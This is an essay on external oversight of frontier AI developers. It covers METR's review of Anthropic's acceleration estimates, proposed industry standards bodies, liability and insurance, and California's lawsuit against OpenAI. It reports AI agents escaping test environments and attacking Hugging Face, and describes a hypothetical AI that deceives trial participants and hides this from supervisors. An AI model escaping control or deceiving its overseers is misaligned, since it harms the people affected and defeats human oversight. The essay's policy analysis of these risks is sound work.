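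So far, METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automated research. METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. It criticised the sample size and framing of Anthropic's staff survey, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic let METR's team into its offices. This is encouraging, but outsiders cannot know whether METR would have written a different review if it had not needed to be invited back.

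### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its most important review to date, METR examined whether AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps to build the next one, a company could reach dangerous capabilities before anyone outside has examined the last set. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold concerning AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

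METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither asked nor was given the chance to try them.

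Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
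| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, while one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees thought the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Brinsa explains that this figure is compatible with a mere doubling because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping.

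These estimates matter because they are so close to the threshold. If the total pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then by a simple calculation AI raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, slightly below the threshold. If the pace tripled, the figure is 2.6, well above it. The evidence fits both, so whoever interprets it can choose either one.

### From "not yet" to "met"

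Anthropic had already made one such choice. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." It was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

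The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not scientifically meaningful when the uncertainty runs from about one to about three. It mattered only because Anthropic had set a cutoff at two and then reported which side of it the estimate fell on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic need not have intended to mislead anyone. A sincere author who hoped the threshold had not been crossed could be expected to publish the central estimate and omit the uncertainty.

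METR published this review and its main assessment on 5 November. Anthropic was then preparing to sell its shares to the public, and it warned in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this decision on its expectations for later models and on how fast it was advancing overall, and not on the observed performance of the models it already had. A day before the second amendment, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the documentation concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company's research is heading.

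Anthropic's reason makes sense for an early warning, because a company that waited until a released model had clearly doubled the pace of research would raise the alarm too late. But Anthropic could have used the same reasoning in August, when the private report already described an acceleration of more than twofold as plausible.

METR's review may have prompted the change, since the statement came five days later. Two other things could also explain it: Anthropic had gained three more months of evidence, and companies face lawsuits if a prospectus misleads investors. The admission could even help Anthropic, because faster progress attracts potential investors as well as worrying people who fear AI. METR clearly did put the August understatement on record, which let the public compare the two positions, but it was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do about the threshold.

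### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the one it described for the team in its offices. METR could reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR wrote that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

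Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions publicly. Brinsa reports that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

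The safety argument is a good one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would be reckless if it is already moving dangerously fast. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead over its rivals, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions which motive prevailed. McCandlish's defence may be entirely correct, but he has a founder's stake in the company and shares the final say over its risk assessments, so he would have a strong reason to make it even if it were wrong.

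The British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

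Brundage and colleagues propose reducing the trade-off by giving the public a summary or redacted text, and giving the whole report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. A regulator bound to secrecy could then check METR's reasoning without passing anything to a competitor. At present, Anthropic decides which outsiders may see the evidence, and it has refused an elected committee's request to see it.

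## Standards bodies funded by the industry

Each developer decides whether to let METR test a model, so a developer that delays a launch after a bad review may lose customers to a rival that nobody has examined. A body whose rules bind every developer can remove that penalty. In the threshold model, removing it lowers a shareholder's threshold from 30% to 10%.

A shared body could do better still if every company suffers from the others' accidents. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and an accident at any one of them would cost each of the five $10 billion, because customers and governments would stop trusting the whole industry. A body that sought only to maximize its members' joint profits would count the full $50 billion. It would also ignore customers who leave a delayed developer for its rivals, since the group keeps them. A month's delay would then cost the group $1 billion,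 and the body would order one whenever the risk exceeded 2%, compared with 10% if an accident hurt only the company that caused it. The 2% threshold is still four times the public's threshold of 0.5%, because the members would bear only a quarter of the $200 billion in damage.

A *self-regulatory organisation* is an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public agency. Each member would still gain by launching early while the others obeyed the rules, so the body needs some way to punish any that launch early.

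The companies that an industry-funded standards body judges also pay for it. If they all have to belong to a single body, none can take its fee to a more lenient one, as a bond issuer can when choosing a credit rating agency. But the members together can still withhold the money the body needs to operate, and a large member may be able to do so alone. If five developers paid equal shares, each would provide a fifth of the budget.

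### The brokers' regulator

The usual model for an AI standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), dates from 1939. FINRA charges members fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Firms that deal with the public generally have to belong, so they can't avoid the fees by resigning, and no single firm pays so much that losing its fees would threaten the budget.

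Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from member firms on FINRA's board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. According to the Cato Institute (2026), Congress gave the SEC more power in 1975 to change self-regulators' rules and enforce federal law directly, after gaps in the self-regulators' work had become apparent.

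FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and can bar a person from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Together, these were FINRA's largest financial penalty at the time.

Industry self-regulation has a mixed record. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the NASD, the industry's self-regulator, had failed to police these dealers, partly because they had too much influence over it. The NASD accepted a censure and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC could correct a captured self-regulator,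 but outsiders found the problem first, and they could do so only because the prices were public, which an AI company's internal test results usually are not.

Public supervision did not help in the case of Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given the organisation credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. SEC staff had suspected him since 1997.

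FINRA also leaves many offenders in business. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. But FINRA does publish the disciplinary records the study used, and no such public records exist for AI developers.

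### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

In the nuclear industry, an accident at one plant threatens the rest. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led to new rules and costs for every American reactor, including the well-run ones. Nine months later, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

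About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers from other utilities, who know what a well-run control room looks like. The team grades the plant. INPO then tells the chief executives of all the utilities how the plants compare, so those with badly run plants face embarrassment in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with good grades.

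This pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room. Early in 1988, after another harsh assessment from INPO, the utility's president resigned and its chairman retired. INPO had known about the trouble early, but the utility did not act until the regulator used its power to close the plant.

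Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry in the following years, but INPO was only partly responsible, because the regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to be candid but means that people who live near a reactor can't check them.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to police one another that American nuclear utilities had in the 1980s. When OpenAI's model breached Hugging Face's systems, the whole industry came under pressure. But most of those utilities had local monopolies, so they could teach one another how to run a reactor without losing customers. An AI company that opens its laboratory to a rival's engineers may lose its lead.

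### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do part of the work on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has chosen and managed most of these employees, under FAA oversight. They have the same conflict of interest as an industry-funded standards body, since they owe a public duty to the FAA but depend on Boeing for their pay and careers.

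Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model.

In its final report in September 2020, the US House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, long enough to lose the aircraft. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey,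 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general said in 2021 that FAA engineers had not fully understood MCAS when they certified the aircraft.

An official advisory committee had been more favourable in January 2020, judging the delegation system sound and doubting that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. Flying did become far safer over the long history of delegation. Delegation works best when the agency understands the design well enough to know which checks it can safely hand over. But Boeing controlled what the FAA knew about MCAS, as well as the careers of the people who were supposed to inform the agency.

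In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each authorised employee and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel found in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder but not impossible, because managers could still influence these employees' salaries and their place in line for furloughs.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on FINRA and puts it under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. He thought most of the money would have to come from the industry, because the body would need top researchers and enough computing power to test large models.

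The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class, wherever it was made. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

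A thirty-day review is longer than the ten business days METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1, but still too short for the six-week test in the release example unless the developer submits the model early or the body can extend the review. As long as review is voluntary, the developer who most needs it can decline.

Peers's *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* listed two of Hassabis's rivals, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the idea's supporters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could restrict access to models it considered too dangerous. Their companies could presumably pass the tests more easily than most, so their support doesn't prove that the plan would restrain them. But each company would also give up some freedom to launch when it liked,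 which would be worth doing mainly if its competitors did the same.

### A standards authority without the government

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. By September the plan had stalled, and the companies went ahead without it.

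OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to one news outlet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies intended to act without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the body's enforcement powers had not been set out. No launch had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

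The fullest account of the plan is a Chinese article by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which is also based on The Information's unnamed sources. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, decide how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The organisers had not agreed whether it should also test models itself, which a centre in the Commerce Department already does to some extent.

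Its possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, although some of the people under discussion had not been approached. Both know the subject well, but each would need to step aside from some decisions. Barnes would be advising a body that accredits organisations like METR, and Christiano would be sitting on the OpenAI Foundation's board while advising the same body, which also oversees OpenAI.

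| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Volunteers at first, later every developer of a frontier model for the US market | Not settled, but Meta probably not at first |
| Public supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Penalty for failing | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no release in the US | Not set out |

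Stan reports that the government's plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the administration, while 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg reportedly also advised President Trump against an industry body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

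On 29 September Meta and Nvidia nevertheless joined Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in signing a voluntary pact at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point pact focused on internal controls and independent audits. "They're going to be policing each other," Trump told reporters (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The pact covers more of the industry than the planned authority would, but it is only morally binding, so a company that broke it to launch first would keep the customers it gained.

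### What the critics expect to go wrong

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who would write the guardrails and whose interests they would protect, not to having guardrails. Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez also has a stake in who writes the rules.

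An older case shows how incumbents can use a safety standard against a competitor. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law, was about to approve plastic conduit for wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers could be liable under competition law.

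Hassabis's plan exempts start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier, which partly addresses this worry. A small company that builds a very capable model would still have to go through the review. If the review cost $20 million in staff time and legal fees, Anthropic would earn that back in less than three hours at its third-quarter 2026 revenue, but a start-up with $200 million in funding would spend a tenth of its money. Open-source developers have another problem, because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But a dangerous model from a small company is no safer than one from Google, so cheaper reviews for small developers would be a better remedy than lower standards.

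Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, warns against rules that entrench a few large companies and reward their investors while the public pays. He accepts self-regulation only as one part of AI policy. ARI, an advocacy group, goes further in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that developers have already backslid on their safety promises and that government must set the standards and punish companies that break them.

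The industry already has a voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum. When an article in Lawfare compared it with FINRA, every major American developer except xAI had joined. The article noted that the forum lacks authority from Congress, compulsory membership and government oversight. The planned authority would also lack all three.

Competition law makes the lack of government oversight more serious. An agreement among rivals to delay their products can be illegal even if their reasons are good. American courts have shielded some coordination in the securities industry from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it closely. AI developers who agreed on a slowdown through a purely private authority would have no comparable protection, so their lawyers might advise against it, even though coordinating a slowdown is what a shared body does best.

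Giving a private body real power raises a constitutional problem. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) introduces a paper by Kevin Frazier on it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not constitutionally expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with power to block a release might therefore need a public agency to review each refusal, and the agency would need enough expertise to judge the refusal independently.

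### Separating the rules from the testing

Three specialists in AI policy have proposed dividing the work so that industry money never pays for the rules. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a majority of public governors is not enough. They point to "composition drift" at FINRA, in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities. Their plan has three parts, each with its own finances:

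| Work | Example | Who pays or carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specifications | Deciding how often a model may exceed its instructions and still pass | Only neutral, non-industry money |
| Testing infrastructure | Building shared software that runs the same test on every model | Industry pays, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body |
| Evaluation | Running the tests and interpreting the results | Public-interest institutions, such as RAND working with a civil-rights group |

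In the release example, the company could help pay for a better test, but it would have no say in what counted as a pass. People outside the industry would decide whether the instructions or the model was at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues would also have each developer sign a multi-year agreement to provide both funds and models, including models it uses internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. They propose stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules to keep evaluators from treating the work as a step towards a job at an AI company. They would certify a company's processes and continuing checks rather than a single version of a model, since models change quickly and the science of testing them is immature. A certified process can still produce a dangerous model, so certification would not replace the decision about whether to release a model.

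Rules and infrastructure are not fully separate, because whoever builds the shared tests affects what evaluators can measure. A specification has little effect if the software cannot test for compliance with it. An industry that paid for excellent tests of hacking and poor tests of deception would influence the results even if it wrote none of the rules.

Neutral funding may also be hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues want no money generated by AI companies to influence the standards. If Anthropic's founders keep their pledge, they will give away stock worth about $111 billion at the offering price, and many of the charities most interested in AI safety may receive some of it. Taxes could pay for the specifications instead, but then the government would control the budget.

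### Keeping the standards away from the White House

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks government control is the greater danger. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. He includes the Treasury's version of a FINRA for AI, which would report to an official the president could dismiss at will. A president could therefore pressure that official to let a friendly company release its model or to hold back a critic's.

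Gadinis proposes that an independent board write a standard for AI developers and that auditors check whether each company followed it. He notes that AI companies already publish safety frameworks and test reports, but that nobody independent verifies that the companies did what those documents describe.

Gadinis takes accounting as his precedent. In 1973 the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it was what he calls a "club". The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board separated from the industry. Its members worked full time, gave up their positions at firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments to the board but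 not its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's rules.

This is good evidence that people can write rules for an industry without working for it or for a government, but weaker evidence that they can do so without government power. The SEC forced the club to reform by withholding something the club wanted, and companies follow the standards because their countries' laws require it. AI developers would have less reason to obey a standard that no government enforced.

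Accounting boards have also given way to pressure. In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the American rules, proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies, which used options heavily, campaigned against the proposal, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it. The board backed down and did not impose the rule until 2004. During the dispute it relied partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced these with a compulsory levy on listed companies. The money still comes from the industry, but no company can withhold it to punish the board. A similar levy on AI developers would not satisfy Nguyen and colleagues, though it would be much safer than voluntary contributions and easier to sustain than donations.

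The Long-Term Stock Exchange has proposed rules that would require an annual independent examination of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, with public reporting, according to a press release from 1 December (Traders Magazine, *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC*, 2026). An exchange can enforce its rules on the companies it lists, under the SEC's supervision. But companies choose where to list, so a developer that disliked the examination could list on another exchange.

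## Liability, regulators and employees who report

A developer that dislikes a stock exchange's rules can list its shares elsewhere, but it has to obey the law wherever it does business. The law can make a company pay for the harm its models cause, give public officials authority over its decisions, or protect and reward staff who report what it hides. Each of these measures relies on people with interests of their own, including insurers, officials and employees.

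### Harm that a company cannot pay for

Suppose an AI company with $500 billion in assets plans a launch that carries a 0.1% chance of an accident doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk for $1 billion is well worth its cost. A court could order the company to pay the full $2 trillion but collect only $500 billion. The company therefore expects to lose 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion, and rejects the precaution because it costs more than that.

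Shavell (1986) proved the general result in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, and so takes too many risks and too little care. In the AI example, doubling the possible damage to $4 trillion would double the expected harm without increasing the company's expected loss. The company might be unable to pay even $500 billion, because much of an AI company's market value comes from future profits that investors might no longer expect after a disaster.

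The problem is less severe under a *negligence* rule, where a company pays for the harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, than under *strict liability*, where it pays however careful it was. Suppose another precaution costs $0.4 billion and halves the risk, a reduction worth $1 billion to the public. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the company's expected payment of $0.5 billion, saving it $0.25 billion, so the company refuses. Under negligence, if courts consider the precaution part of reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing after an accident, so it saves the whole $0.5 billion and agrees.

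But courts need to know what reasonable care is. Weil, a law professor, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that after a road accident a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger. In an AI case, a court would likewise ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, and probably not whether it should have released such a model at all. Nobody yet knows which precautions make a very capable model safe, so a developer could follow every established practice, cause a disaster and still escape liability. Weil would therefore apply strict liability to frontier AI, as courts already do to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

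### Damages for near misses

Even under strict liability, a company may not have enough assets to pay for the harm it causes. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies, while they can still pay, for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so the court awards each participant a further $20 million in punitive damages.

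The sum is right only if deploying such a system almost always leads to a small accident and a lawsuit. If it did so one time in ten, a company would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion, and courts would have to make each award ten times larger. Weil accepts that the plan needs many near misses. Punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might produce no near misses.

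Companies might also prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, an online discussion of the proposal, concedes this and suggests basing damages on how closely each kind of small harm is linked to the large one. A developer would then pay more for harm caused by a deceptive AI system than by a clumsy one. That is sensible, but a jury would have to judge how closely the harms are linked, and safety researchers disagree about that.

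American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's example requires 200 times. He has some support from a 1993 case, in which the court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did.

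Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that a regulator who sets safety rules has to make the same estimate before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a good answer to people who prefer regulation, but it does not make the jury's estimate more accurate.

Weil admits that lawsuits cannot address some of the pressure from rivals. If one developer publishes research that helps others catch up, and a frightened competitor then launches a dangerous model too early, the victims can sue only the competitor.

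### What insurers would gain

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could not release a model unless it persuaded an insurer that the model was safe or found enough capital to cover the risk itself. The premium would be due at launch, so executives who dismissed the risk of an accident would still have to pay for it.

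AI companies are unlikely to buy enough liability insurance voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A company that owes nothing for an accident has nothing to insure. For this reason, the Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) told California's policymakers that insurance was unlikely to work without liability.

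However, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to weaken care when they cannot. A client who pays the same premium however careful it is has less reason to spend money on safety.

Experience with insurance against hacking suggests that AI insurers would learn little about how safe their clients are. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe insurers who rely on long questionnaires that miss important technical details, and who set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry. Clients who improve their security therefore save little. Insurers who inspect more thoroughly may lose business, because brokers and clients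 dislike it. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers send in sometimes discourage investigators from recording which safeguards were missing, because the record might help someone sue. Good lawyers can increase an insurer's profits by reducing the claims it pays, even if they do nothing to prevent accidents.

An insurer's loss also stops at the policy limit. An insurer that must pay at most $50 billion has no more reason to prevent a $2 trillion accident than a $50 billion one. Existing limits are far lower. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, puts OpenAI's cover at roughly $300 million and the limits of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million. Many insurers want to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and state commissioners have approved more than 80% of their requests to do so. CSIS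 says this is mainly because insurers can't see which models a client uses or whether its safeguards exist.

Fire insurers did better. In 1896 they founded the body that writes much of America's fire code, and they still reward towns that enforce it. But fires are common enough to provide good statistics, and an inspector can see whether a building has sprinklers.

Developers know more about frontier models than any outside insurer does, which is one reason to have them insure one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a non-profit insurer owned by the developers it covers, like the one that insures American nuclear plants. It also suggests that if a catastrophe bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry should pay the remaining damages. In the first example, four other developers with $500 billion each could cover the unpaid $1.5 trillion. The five together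 would then face the whole expected loss of $2 billion and have good reason to insist on the $1 billion precaution. The arrangement would fail if the accident also destroyed the other four companies' value.

CSIS prefers that the federal government eventually cover losses too large for private insurers. The government already helps to do this for nuclear accidents, under a 1957 law that caps operators' liability. Such coverage would help victims and encourage businesses to adopt AI. Weil objects that a cap removes the reason to prevent the worst accidents, and that a cap was acceptable for nuclear power because regulators knew how to make a reactor safe.

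### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a near miss, the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part over about two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

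The state argues that this conduct is a public nuisance and that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards. It does not have to show that anyone suffered a catastrophe. It wants civil penalties and a court order to change OpenAI's practices. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of ten million misled users, the maximum would be $25 billion.

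No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If that is true, penalizing only OpenAI would partly reward rivals that run the same risks, although it would also show them what the next accident might cost them.

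The case also shows how hard it is to obtain evidence from an unwilling company. Bonta served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, an official who can legally demand documents knows less about these incidents than many OpenAI employees do.

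### How an industry captures its regulator

A public agency could act before an accident and would not need to prove damages. The classic reason to doubt that it would serve the public comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example by using licences to keep out competitors.

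His explanation depends on who has enough at stake to take part. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $1 billion each, and would spare 300 million people an expected loss of $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company would be willing to spend millions to defeat it, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to save $20, so officials would hear mostly from the companies.

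Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. His theory explains later events less well. Around 1980 Congress removed many of the rules that protected airlines and trucking companies from competition, although most of those companies fought to keep them.

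Capture can also happen when officials hope to work for the firms they regulate. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient to other firms that might have hired them. But an official can also impress a future employer by being tough. A 2015 study of 336 SEC lawyers by Ed deHaan and three colleagues found that those who left for law firms that defend companies had generally enforced the law more aggressively, though this was less clear for lawyers based in Washington. The results may differ because tough enforcement shows a law firm that a lawyer is skilled, whereas a company applying for a patent benefits from a lenient examiner.

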